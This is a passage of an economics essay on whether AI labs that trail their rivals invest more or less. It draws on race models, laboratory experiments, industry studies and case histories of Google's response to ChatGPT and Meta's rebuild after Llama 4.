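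If long shots explained the AI cases, we would expect trailing labs to put their money into methods the leaders had neglected. Google, Meta and xAI mostly bought what the leaders bought: chips, data centres and experienced researchers. They keep some of their research methods secret, so they may have taken risks that outsiders can't see. But their largest expenses look more like an attempt to do what the leaders were doing, on a bigger scale.

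### What a failed catch-up leaves behind

Unlike the research spending in these models, chips keep some value after a failure. A company can rent them out, sell them or use them for other work, which lowers the cost of losing.

In the earlier example of a $100 billion prize, a firm two years behind could spend $10 billion to raise its chance of winning from 5% to 10%, a gain worth only $5 billion. Now suppose the $10 billion buys a data centre that would be worth $6 billion in another use if the firm lost. The firm would still lose 90% of the time, so it can expect to recover $5.4 billion. Adding the $5 billion from its better chance of winning gives $10.4 billion, slightly more than the data centre cost. The firm would break even if the data centre were worth about $5.6 billion in another use.

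A firm level with its rival gains less from resale value than a firm that is behind, because it is less likely to lose and need it. If spending $10 billion raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65%, it loses 35% of the time and recovers an average of $2.1 billion.

| Resale value after losing | Laggard's expected net gain | Level firm's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$5 billion | $5 billion |
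| $6 billion | $0.4 billion | $7.1 billion |
| $10 billion | $4 billion | $8.5 billion |

The level firm gains more from the investment even when both firms could recover every dollar. In this example, resale value can explain why a lab that is far behind spends at all, but not why it would spend more than if it were level.

How much a lab can recover depends on what it bought and how soon it gives up. It can recover nothing it spent on salaries. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) compares how quickly AI models and the servers that run them lose value. Meta spreads the cost of its servers over five and a half years, which the paper converts to a loss of about 26% in the first year. At that rate, $10 billion of servers would be worth $7.4 billion after one year and $5.5 billion after two, the latter slightly below the break-even point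 in the example. The estimated value of a trained model falls by 96% in a year, about ten times as fast as the value of the servers in logarithmic terms.

A chip's accounting value can also differ from its sale price. If a lab fails because its rivals' models are better, those rivals may pay well for its chips, but if it fails because demand for AI has collapsed, many companies will be trying to sell chips at once. Resale value therefore protects a lab much better against losing to rivals than against an industry-wide fall in demand.

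Equipment that keeps its value may also help a laggard borrow. In an extension of their model, López-Salido and colleagues assume that the profits a firm can pledge to lenders limit how much it can raise. This limit can restrict laggards' research but doesn't affect leaders with a large advantage. A company with a large profitable business elsewhere doesn't have this problem, whatever its rank in AI.

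### How quickly a lab loses its place

Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that a trailing lab that paused for a year to save money would lose most of its customers. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every major lab and can switch by changing one line of text. Their weekly records run from February 2024 to October 2026 and cover 358 model versions from 41 labs. They combined these records with prices and with benchmark results from Artificial Analysis.

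The typical frontier model lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival labs took about four fifths of the lost share. The typical model still on sale after a year had only about 8% less revenue in dollars, because spending on the platform had grown about twelvefold.

Zhang and colleagues estimate how much market share a lab would lose if it stopped releasing models by multiplying three numbers. The first, 2.74, measures how strongly buyers respond to ability: a model one standard deviation more capable gets about 15 times the share. The second is the proportion of the market held by everyone else, 0.73 for a typical leading lab. The third is the yearly advance of the frontier, 1.03 standard deviations. The result is a decline of 2.07 in the natural logarithm of the lab's share, or about 87% in a year, which would reduce a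 lab with 27% of the market to 3% or 4%.

This is calculated from a demand model because the leading labs didn't actually stop. The same formula came within 8% of the measured decline for individual model versions, which is encouraging. But OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most, and large companies with negotiated contracts are slower to switch. The data also leave out the labs' own apps, including those through which Google and Meta reach most of their users.

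The estimate means that a trailing lab must keep paying to release better models or lose most of its revenue from customers who can switch. This differs from a losing penalty because the revenue can't fall below zero. The rapid decline also reduces the reward for catching up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at a 60% profit margin, a model needs annualised revenue of about three times its development cost within a month of launch to recover that cost.

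A lab's knowledge lasts longer than any one model. After a release that put a lab well ahead of the average of the leading labs, its advantage fell from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The return on catching up therefore comes largely from the later models that catching up makes possible.

Zhang and colleagues also ask whether the labs together invest too much or too little. A lab that improves its model takes some profit from its rivals, which doesn't benefit society. It also gives customers more value than they pay for, and the lab earns nothing from that extra value. In their main calculation, the profit taken from rivals is 74% of the extra value, so the labs together invest too little. The result assumes that rivals don't change their plans in response, though a simulation in which they do leads to the same conclusion. The calculation counts only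 profits, customers' gains and the cost of compute, so it leaves out any harm to other people, including a shared risk of disaster. It also doesn't show that trailing labs in particular should spend more.

The paper's two models of how labs respond to each other give very different predictions about a lab that has fallen behind. In the first, labs improve gradually by spending continuously, and a lab 0.3 standard deviations behind, or about three and a half months at the frontier's current speed, invests almost nothing. In the second, a lab can pay a fixed cost to release a model level with the research frontier, however old its last model was. At the release costs for which the simulation settles down, the lead changes hands between two and twelve times a year. Both models use the same estimates of demand, so whether a lagging lab gives up depends on whether it has to close the gap gradually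 or can do it with one release.

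## Experiments and industry data on firms that are behind

Nobody knows for sure whether an AI lab has to close a gap gradually or can do it with one release. In a laboratory experiment, researchers set that rule, explain it to the players and observe how those who are behind respond. Experiments therefore test whether, when the models' assumptions hold, people who are behind act as the models predict. Industry data show what real firms did, but it is harder to tell which assumptions held.

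### The step-by-step model as a game

Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues turned the step-by-step model into a computer game in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018). In December 2013, 86 people, most of them students in Zurich, played it in pairs for money. The leader earned 200 points a round and the player behind earned nothing. Players who were level earned 100 points each in the version without competition and nothing in the version with full competition.

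On their turn to invest, players could buy a chance of moving up one step. The cost rose with the square of the chance, so a 20% chance cost 24 points and a 40% chance cost 96. Players who were behind got a 30% chance for free, to represent copying, and could add up to 50 percentage points to it. When the players were a step apart, only the one behind could invest, so the gap never grew.

After each round, the game had a 10% chance of ending in some sessions (the long horizon) and an 80% chance in others (the short horizon). Before the first round, every player chose how much to invest if they started level and how much if they started behind, and the computer then picked the starting position at random. The main analysis uses only these first choices, so a player's position doesn't reflect skill or earlier effort.

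The table shows the average chance of success that players bought, not counting the free 30%. The predictions come from solving the game for players who care only about their expected earnings.

| Horizon and competition | Level, predicted | Level, actual | Behind, predicted | Behind, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, none | 10% | 21% | 10% | 26% |
| Short, full | 19% | 27% | 0% | 15% |
| Long, none | 17% | 28% | 17% | 30% |
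| Long, full | 35% | 38% | 5% | 24% |

Competition changed investment in the direction the theory predicts. With a long horizon, it led level players to invest about 10 points (35%) more and players who were behind to invest about 6 points (20%) less. With a short horizon, level players invested about 6 points (28%) more, and players who were behind invested about 11 points (42%) less. All four effects are statistically significant at the 1% level.

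The horizon mattered because a player who draws level under full competition earns nothing immediately and gains only a chance to take the lead in a later round. If the game has an 80% chance of ending after each round, there probably won't be a later round. A lab that expects the AI race to end soon should therefore be easier to discourage than one that expects to compete for decades. The evidence for the difference between horizons is weaker than the evidence for the effect of competition itself, because the difference was clear in one test but only marginal in a regression.

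Players who were behind invested much less than level players under full competition (24% against 38% with a long horizon), but slightly more without competition.

Players who were behind also invested far more than would have maximized their earnings. The excess was at least 13 points in every version, compared with 3 to 11 points for level players. In the short game with full competition, catching up was worth almost nothing, but players who were behind still invested enough to have a 15% chance of doing it. Practice made little difference. By the third attempt at the short game, competition cut their investment by about 13 points instead of 11, still well short of the predicted drop to zero.

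In a second experiment, 118 people played for 50 rounds, taking turns to invest, with no limit on the gap. Players one step behind invested most under full competition in the early rounds, but in the late rounds they invested most when there was no competition. That fits the horizon effect, because a player near the end has little time left to profit from a lead. But by the late rounds a player's position depended on earlier choices, so this result is weaker evidence than the first experiment.

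### How far behind players have to be before they quit

In the second Zurich experiment, players were at most one step apart about 80% of the time, so it offers little evidence about large gaps. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) started some players well behind and tested a version of the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a follower two or more steps behind should quit and the leader should then reduce its effort.

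In the experiment, 94 people in Montreal each played ten races against changing opponents. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20 units, which the players shared if they finished together. In each round, a player could invest nothing, spend 0.2 units to advance one point, or spend 0.8 units to advance two. If both players invested, each got an extra point for learning from the other, so a player who stopped investing also lost that point.

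Average effort, on a scale from 0 to 2, followed the predicted order. In the longer races, it was 1.65 for players who were tied, 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for followers. But followers who were slightly behind mostly kept competing, although the theory predicted they would stop.

| Points behind | No effort | Low effort | Full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 47% |
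| 4 | 53% | 16% | 31% |

Players did get discouraged, but only when they were about three times as far behind as the theory predicts. They made no effort in 65% of rounds when five points behind and in 92% when six points behind. When both players make full effort, each gains three points a round, so a two-point gap is less than one round of progress. A six-point gap is two rounds and more than a third of the longest race.

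Continuing to compete was usually a bad investment for a player who was behind. If both players went all out, one who started two points behind would pay 4 units and lose. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. If followers won the other 5%, their chance at the prize was worth only 1 unit on average.

Players seem to have learned this. Followers' average effort fell from 1.10 in the first half to 0.95 in the second in sessions that began with long races, and from 0.97 to 0.59 in sessions that began with short ones. The heads of AI companies can't practise on ten races first, so they may be more like the players in the first half. But they have advisers and far more at stake, which might make them more careful than students playing for about $30.

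Earlier experiments fit the theory less well. In Zizzo's test of the Harris and Vickers model, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. Tied players invested more as they approached the finish, as predicted, but players in general also invested more the further they had progressed, which the theory did not explain. The race also did not become more like a monopoly as the gap widened.

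Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with many prizes and no fixed end, which resemble the AI industry more than a race for a single patent does. In theory, a small change in such a race can decide whether the rivals keep competing or one of them leads for good. The players' behaviour changed much less than the theory predicts, and most versions of the game tended to produce a lasting leader. A model in which players usually choose the more profitable option but sometimes make mistakes fit their behaviour better.

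Together, these experiments make it less surprising that a lab a few months behind would keep spending, even if the discouragement models describe its incentives correctly. But they don't explain why it would spend more than if it were level. Level players tried hardest in the Montreal races, and in Zurich, players who were behind invested more than level players only when there was no competition.

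### Disk drives, drugs and British industry

By contrast, Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that computer disk drive makers that trailed the leader innovated more. The pattern held after he allowed for technological opportunities, limits on financing, and firms entering and leaving the industry. It was weaker where rivalry probably mattered less, such as among firms that made drives for their own computers.

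Lerner linked this result to economist Jennifer Reinganum's work, in which a leader gains less from a new product because the product would partly replace the leader's existing sales. Suppose the maker of the best drive earns $60 million a year and a rival earns $10 million. A better drive that earned its maker $70 million a year would add $10 million to the leader's profit and $60 million to the rival's. But the leader also has a reason to innovate, to stop the rival from taking its $60 million, so the result depends on how uncertain and how large the innovation is. It also requires that the rival can leapfrog the leader.

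In *Is AI like disk drives*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the poster asks whether the same thing happens in AI. The poster reasons that a trailing firm with the best new product can take customers from everyone, while a leader mostly keeps the customers it has. One commenter suggests treating labs as neck and neck when the gap between them is small and expecting something like a monopoly when it is large, but gives no cutoff.

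Lerner's result is hard to apply to budgets because he measured innovation, and firms can innovate more often when they are behind without spending more. Suppose two labs have the same constant budget and take turns releasing a model every six months, each better than the last. The lab that is behind will always be the next to innovate, because the leader has just released a model. Anyone using the AI rankings of late 2026 to show that trailing labs try harder would first have to rule out this explanation.

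*Racing to Invest* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) examines spending directly, using ten large drug companies' internal records for individual research programmes. If the firms had been matching each other's budgets, one firm's spending should have moved with its rivals'. The correlation was weak once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for events that affected all of the firms.

The study did not compare leaders with laggards, so its result neither supports nor contradicts the discouragement prediction. But it suggests caution in interpreting the industry-wide rise in AI capex. When a scientific advance makes research more promising for everyone, firms raise their budgets together and can look as if they are reacting to each other.

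Cockburn and Henderson also found that a firm's research was more productive when its rivals' research went well, which they interpreted as firms learning from each other. A rival's breakthrough can then help a laggard's research by showing which approach works, even if it hurts the laggard's sales. In the Montreal races too, players invested more after a round in which they had gained from the rival's research. A lab that sees a competitor succeed may therefore spend more, even without fear of losing, because its own spending now produces better results.

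The clearest industry evidence for discouragement comes from Britain. In *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (2007), Aghion, Blundell and colleagues studied how existing firms reacted when foreign companies set up new operations in their industry. They measured productivity growth at individual business sites and counted the US patents of firms listed on the London Stock Exchange. The data cover 1987 to 1993, according to the catalogue entry for the published version (2009).

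Foreign companies may avoid entering industries in which local firms are about to improve. Aghion and his co-authors therefore looked at entry that resulted from the same kinds of policy change as in the 2005 study, such as privatisations and the European Union's single market. They also allowed for trade and existing competition, which the same policies could have changed.

The threat of entry led existing firms to innovate more in industries close to the technological frontier, but discouraged innovation in industries far behind it. This is because a firm near the frontier can hold off an advanced entrant by innovating, while a firm far behind will probably lose its market whether it innovates or not.

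ChatGPT looks like this kind of entry, since a newcomer with advanced technology threatened established companies. But Aghion and his co-authors measured how far whole industries were from the frontier, by comparing each British industry's productivity with that of its American counterpart. By that measure, Google, Meta and xAI all belong to an industry at the frontier, whatever their rank within it. We would therefore expect all three to fight back, but we can't use the study to predict whether Meta would fight less hard than Google.

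### Firms that narrowly lost

Comparing leaders with laggards can mislead because weak firms are more likely both to fall behind and to spend little. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, tried to avoid this problem by studying firms that raced to patent the same idea. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Firms that narrowly won should be much like firms that narrowly lost, so later differences between them are probably due to the result of the race.

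Winners of patent races did 14% more follow-on innovation, according to IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), and losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention. About 10% to 11% of all patents were part of a race, as were 16% of computing patents.

Losing therefore reduced effort on average, even among firms that had been nearly level. But the loser of a patent race is legally required to find a way around the winner's patent or give up the idea. When one AI lab releases a model that can write software, a rival can still release its own the following month. The patent results are therefore better evidence about losers that the winner can shut out than about those that are merely late.

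### Missing a target instead of trailing a rival

Researchers who study organisations argue that managers compare results with a goal based on the firm's past performance and that of similar firms, and look for a remedy when results fall short. New products are an obvious one. Greve's 2003 study of Japanese shipbuilders and Chen and Miller's 2007 study of American manufacturers are standard references for the finding that firms below their targets spend more on research. The same theory allows for the opposite reaction when a firm is close to failure, because managers may freeze or try to save cash.

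A firm can meet its targets while trailing its rival, or miss them while leading, so the theory's prediction for Meta depends on which target mattered to its managers. Meta's sales were growing strongly when Llama 4 disappointed, so if the target was profit, the theory predicts no reaction. If Zuckerberg's target was to have one of the best models, Meta had clearly missed it and should have searched harder. A fair test would need evidence of what the company was aiming for beforehand, because it's easy to choose a target that fits the reaction afterward.

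Firms may freeze when they are close to failure, so rich and poor laggards may behave differently, a distinction the simplest race models don't make. A trailing lab inside a profitable company can miss its target badly without being close to bankruptcy, while a start-up with the same model and no profits may have to choose between funding research and staying in business.

Chen and Ming (2022), in *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion*, found a split of this kind among American manufacturers between 1970 and 2010. They identified years when an industry's total profit, after removing its trend, was in the bottom 5%. They then ranked the firms in each industry by how research-intensive they had been the year before. After a bad year, the most research-intensive firms raised their research intensity and the least research-intensive firms lowered theirs.

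In Chen and Ming's model, firms respond differently to lost profit because research costs some of them less than others. After a small loss, both kinds of firm try harder, to win the profit back. After a very large loss, both cut back, because recovery would take too many successes. After a loss between these extremes, the firm with low research costs tries harder and the one with high costs gives up. Their simulation of a 20% fall in industry profit produced this split.

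This fits neither theory perfectly. The firms that increased their effort were reacting to bad results, as organisation researchers would expect. But they were also the strongest researchers, and in the model such firms are usually the leaders. The bad year hit the whole industry, whereas Llama 4 was a setback for one company in a booming market. Research intensity is also not the same as rank. Meta was far behind on models in 2025 but had plenty of researchers and chips, so on Chen and Ming's measure it might belong with the firms that increased their effort.

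### Where the results clash

The findings on disk drives and British industry conflict most directly. In disk drives, firms that trailed innovated more, while in British industries far from the frontier, the threat of advanced entrants discouraged innovation. Both results make sense if a firm's effort depends on whether success would be enough to win customers. A disk-drive maker with the best new product could take customers from the leader, but a British firm far behind an American entrant might improve a great deal and still lose.

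The Montreal experiment also fits this, since players kept competing while they could imagine catching up and quit when they couldn't. How far behind a firm is does matter, but the point at which it gives up depends on how much of the gap a single success can close. For AI labs, whether a release like Muse Wonder can win back customers therefore matters much more than how many months the lab is behind.

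The findings also differ because the researchers measured different things. The laboratory experiments measured how much players paid, Lerner and the British study measured what firms achieved, and Chen and Ming measured research relative to the size of the firm. Copying can let a laggard innovate faster while spending less, so a study of innovation and a study of budgets can reach opposite conclusions about the same industry.

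None of the industry studies includes firms like today's largest AI companies, which can spend more than $100 billion on capex in a year. An average across hundreds of manufacturers may be a poor guide to a company whose founder can overrule its other shareholders, or one that can pay for a failed attempt out of a year's profit. The experiments avoid some of these differences between firms only because they leave out everything that makes a company unusual.

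There are also too few AI labs for a separate statistical test. If each trailing lab were equally likely to spend more or less than it would have if level with its rivals, three labs out of three would still spend more one time in eight by chance. Google, Meta and xAI are well-known examples because they spent so much, so they are not a fair sample of labs that fell behind. A fair count would have to include labs that gave up, such as Inflection, and would need an estimate of what each lab would have spent without the setback. With so few companies, that estimate has to come from their plans, their finances and the order of their decisions.

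## Google after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, when Google had no comparable product to offer the public. Because this setback has an exact date, Google's decisions are easier to put in order than those of the other trailing labs.

Before ChatGPT's release, most observers considered Google the world leader in AI research, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the neural network design that ChatGPT uses. DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014 for roughly $500 million, had built programs that beat the world champion at Go and predicted the shapes of proteins.

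### The chatbots Google didn't release

Google also had its own chatbots. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, worked on one called Meena. When Google decided not to release it, he and a colleague left in 2021 to found the chatbot start-up Character.AI, according to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*. Google did not release LaMDA to the public either, though its abilities were similar to ChatGPT's. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether that had been a "missed opportunity", Entrepreneur reports. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that the company faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more cautiously.

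Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis give a less flattering reason in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*. They write that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but Google blocked its release for fear of disrupting its main business. That would fit Lerner's explanation of his disk drive results, since a chatbot might have replaced some of Google's existing sales. Once ChatGPT was available, holding back a chatbot no longer protected Google's search engine.

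Google already had the technology for a chatbot but hadn't released it, so it could announce Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. A company without the technology would have had to do the research first, which can take years and may fail.

Google's unreleased models were unfinished. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway, and that the chatbot still had "a lot of issues" at the time. The novelist Robin Sloan tested a Google writing assistant before ChatGPT came out and soon found it of little use (Fortune, 2023). So Google was behind partly because it was cautious and partly because its product wasn't good enough.

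### From Bard to a single research group

In December 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google saw ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had stepped back in 2019 but reportedly returned to discuss AI strategy with executives. CNBC found from internal documents that product teams were also testing a search page built around questions and answers.

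Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023. In an advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell as much as 9% on February 8 (Olson, 2023, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*).

The larger change came on April 20, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), he told employees they needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decisions. The merger would also combine the company's researchers and computing power. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Pichai wanted "one focused team" and had made Dean chief scientist. Dean's first big project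 would be a series of models that could handle images and sound as well as text.

Neither announcement mentions ChatGPT or says Google was behind. The timing suggests that the merger was a response to OpenAI, and Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, describe it that way. But Alphabet had already begun bringing DeepMind closer to the rest of the company. In February it said it would stop reporting DeepMind's costs under "Other Bets", its category for more speculative businesses.

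### What the merger changed

Before the merger, the two groups had their own models, code and priorities, and The Next Web describes a rivalry between them. In a 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean said that Brain had a team working on language models, other teams at Brain and Google Research worked on models that combined text and images, and DeepMind had its own versions of both. He wrote a one-page memo saying it was "stupid" to split the company's compute and best people this way, and proposed a single model. That model became Gemini, Latin for "twins", which Dean named partly after the two groups.

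The podcast's host said a former manager at Google and OpenAI thought that OpenAI would bet everything on one project, while Google gave everyone a quota of compute. Dean said he somewhat agreed.

Pooling resources can increase the effort behind a model without increasing the budget. If three teams with 10,000 chips each combine them for one project, that project has three times the compute any one team had. A researcher who looked only at Google's total research spending would miss this kind of response to falling behind.

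The merger left some model-building teams in Google Research. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google would move them into Google DeepMind. He said that an earlier decision to unify its AI infrastructure teams had allowed "smarter compute allocation".

The first Gemini model came out in December 2023, nine months after OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini soon produced historically inaccurate images, and Google admitted that it had "missed the mark." Later, Google's AI-written search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks.

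In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought back Shazeer and some of his team. It also got a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology, according to Quartz (2026). Shazeer, who reportedly made between $750 million and $1 billion from the deal, became one of Gemini's three leaders, alongside Dean and Oriol Vinyals. He stayed for less than two years before joining OpenAI in June 2026. A company that spends on researchers rather than data centres risks losing part of that investment to a competitor.

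### The return to the frontier in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and it took first place in the best-known ranking based on users' votes. There is a stronger case that Google had fully returned to the frontier by November, when it released Gemini 3. Kan and colleagues, who otherwise criticize Google harshly, call Gemini 3 Pro "arguably the best model in the world" at the time. Goldman cites its strong results in mathematics, coding and tasks that combine text with images.

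OpenAI's reaction supports the later date. On December 1, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own. In a memo reported by The Information, he told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. He was probably worried about how many people used Gemini as well as about the model itself, since Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October.

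The Harris and Vickers model would predict Altman's decision, because in that model both firms try harder as the gap between them closes. But he may have moved people and compute from other projects without raising OpenAI's total research spending.

### Behind again in 2026

Google lost its place within months. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), by August 2026 its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was well past its June target, and the company had lost Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. On August 5, Hassabis handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer. Dean announced that he was leaving to start a company with Vinyals and two other senior colleagues.

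Two days later, Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth and wrote that Google's chance of returning to the frontier had "dropped to zero". Less than eight weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users. It scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model in the tier above its cheaper Flash models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

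Later releases confirmed the recovery. By November 18, Google had released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) shows that Google also did well in Arena's blind-vote ranking.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Google's position |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Kan and colleagues' assessment | Eighth or ninth |
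| September 30 | Artificial Analysis index | Argon level with GPT-6 Astra at 53 |
| October 28 | Revised Artificial Analysis index | Carbon first with 59 |
| November 9–15 | Arena votes | Carbon (1526) and Argon (1522) effectively tied for first |
| November 18 | Revised Artificial Analysis index | Neon third with 61, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic |

Google's chatbot kept gaining users while its models fell behind. The Gemini app had 900 million users in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), and more than 950 million a month by August. Developers' use of Gemini through Google's own service also grew, though growth slowed from 60% in the first quarter to 38% in the second. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of how quickly a lab would lose customers applies to developers who can switch easily. But Google could offer Gemini to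 people who already used its search engine and other products, so it had more time to recover.

### Why did Google recover?

The 2023 merger is a plausible cause of the recovery in 2025. It put Google's compute and best researchers behind one model, and Gemini 2.5 came out almost a year after Pichai moved the remaining model-building teams into Google DeepMind. But the same merged group fell behind in 2026, so the merger wasn't enough to keep Google at the frontier.

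The change of leadership in August 2026 is a less convincing explanation for the second recovery. Hassabis mentioned Gemini 4 when he announced his new role, so his team had probably already done much of the work. Google was also able to release a frontier model without the researchers it had just lost, though some may have worked on Gemini 4 before they left.

According to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), Kavukcuoglu attributes Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In August, Kan and colleagues had argued that Google lacked the conviction to pursue it. If Kavukcuoglu is right, a lab's internal models may matter more to its chances of catching up than its released ones.

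Google's existing assets helped too. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and tries to anticipate what AI models will need from them two to six years ahead. Axios' *Google, the sleeping AI giant, awakens* (2025) reports that leading AI executives all named Google when asked which American competitor they feared most. The article cites Google's scientists, data and income.

But Google also had chips, data and plenty of cash when it was behind, in late 2022 and mid-2026, so these assets alone can't explain why its position changed. They did let Google survive a poor launch and pay for another attempt, which a start-up with no profits might not have managed.

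The effect of extra spending is harder to judge. Google's capex rose enormously over this period, but many of the chips it bought or made were for customers, including its competitors. Some of the spending therefore helped Anthropic, a lab that was ahead of Google. Kan and colleagues estimated that Google would sell more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, in addition to the hundreds of thousands that Google's cloud business already rented to the lab.

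This complicates the earlier argument about resale value. If a rival will pay a high price for the chips now, the lab gives up more income by using them to train its own models.

Kan and colleagues expected this to push Google out of the race for the frontier. They estimated Gemini's annualised revenue at $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and forecast about $200 billion from AI cloud services and chip sales by the end of 2027. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets Gemini's current revenue against a forecast for cloud and chip revenue about 18 months later. Google supplied Anthropic and still returned to the frontier.

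Pooling is the best supported of these explanations for the first recovery, because Google's own executives describe a clear change in how the company used its compute and researchers. Extra spending must also have mattered, since the cost of training a frontier model kept rising, but there are no public figures for how much of that spending went to Gemini.

### Was Google ever a laggard?

In the step-by-step models, a laggard has worse technology than its rival. Google probably did not fit that description in December 2022. It had invented the transformer, and it had working chatbots and far more money than OpenAI. If the two companies were close to neck and neck in technology, the models would predict heavy spending by both, and Google's response to ChatGPT would not be evidence against the discouragement prediction.

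By 2023, Google looked more like a laggard. Bard was a weak product, and the first Gemini came out nine months after GPT-4. But nine months might be only one step in the 2005 model of Aghion and colleagues, in which a firm one step behind spends less than it would if it were level with its rival, but doesn't quit. Google didn't quit, but nobody can observe what it would have spent on Gemini if it had been level with OpenAI.

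Mid-2026 is a better test, because by then Google's released models were much weaker than the leaders'. But Gemini 4 was already in development, so the rankings probably made the company look further behind than it was. Google's managers could see their own progress and may have kept investing because they expected to catch up soon. Google is therefore a weak counterexample to the discouragement prediction, even though it spent heavily and recovered twice.

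## Meta after Llama 4, 2025 to 2026

Meta is a better test than Google of what a company does when its technology is actually behind. Google had unreleased chatbots when ChatGPT appeared, but Meta had nothing comparable in reserve when Llama 4 disappointed, and its next model took a year.

### What Meta promised with Llama 4

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It said that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks. It also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which it was still training. Meta said Behemoth beat leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on several math and science tests, but a year later Meta had not released it.

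The dispute over test results began with LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Meta took second place with an experimental version of Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and that differed from the one people could download. The public version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Meta was also accused, more seriously, of training the models on test questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of its generative AI group, denied. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the models were released, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. That is a less serious charge than training on test questions, and it is consistent with what happened at LMArena.

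Independent scores were low. Maverick got 18 on the Artificial Analysis index and Scout got 13, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026).

### A phone call, a memo and $14.3 billion

Zuckerberg began asking people outside the company for advice that same month, according to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). One of them was Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to most of the leading labs. They spoke for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Its first two principles were that Meta needed a small number of very good people and should be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said he was "not happy with the trajectory" of Llama 4 and was ready to rebuild the team.

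This account ties the rebuild to the setback much more directly than any budget figure does. But Zuckerberg and Wang gave it on a podcast released the day they launched a new model, when they had a strong incentive to make the rebuild sound decisive.

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang moved to Meta with some of his staff. Outsiders can't tell how much of the price was for the shares and how much was for Wang. The deal was one of Meta's clearest reactions to Llama 4, and its price equaled about a fifth of Meta's capex for 2025. Capex doesn't include the deal, however, because Meta was buying shares instead of equipment.

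At the end of June, Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, took charge of AI products. The first recruits included researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became chief scientist in July.

Meta later set up a second AI unit under another executive, Maher Saba, to supply data for improving its models. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging his bet on Wang, according to Fortune (2026).

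The largest commitment came at the end of 2025, when Zuckerberg approved spending that he loosely estimated at $100 billion to $200 billion. He said on a podcast that he had not yet seen the new models. Wang said companies have to make such decisions "long before there's proof points" (Wallace, 2026, *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*). Meta's chief financial officer warned Wang that failure would be very costly.

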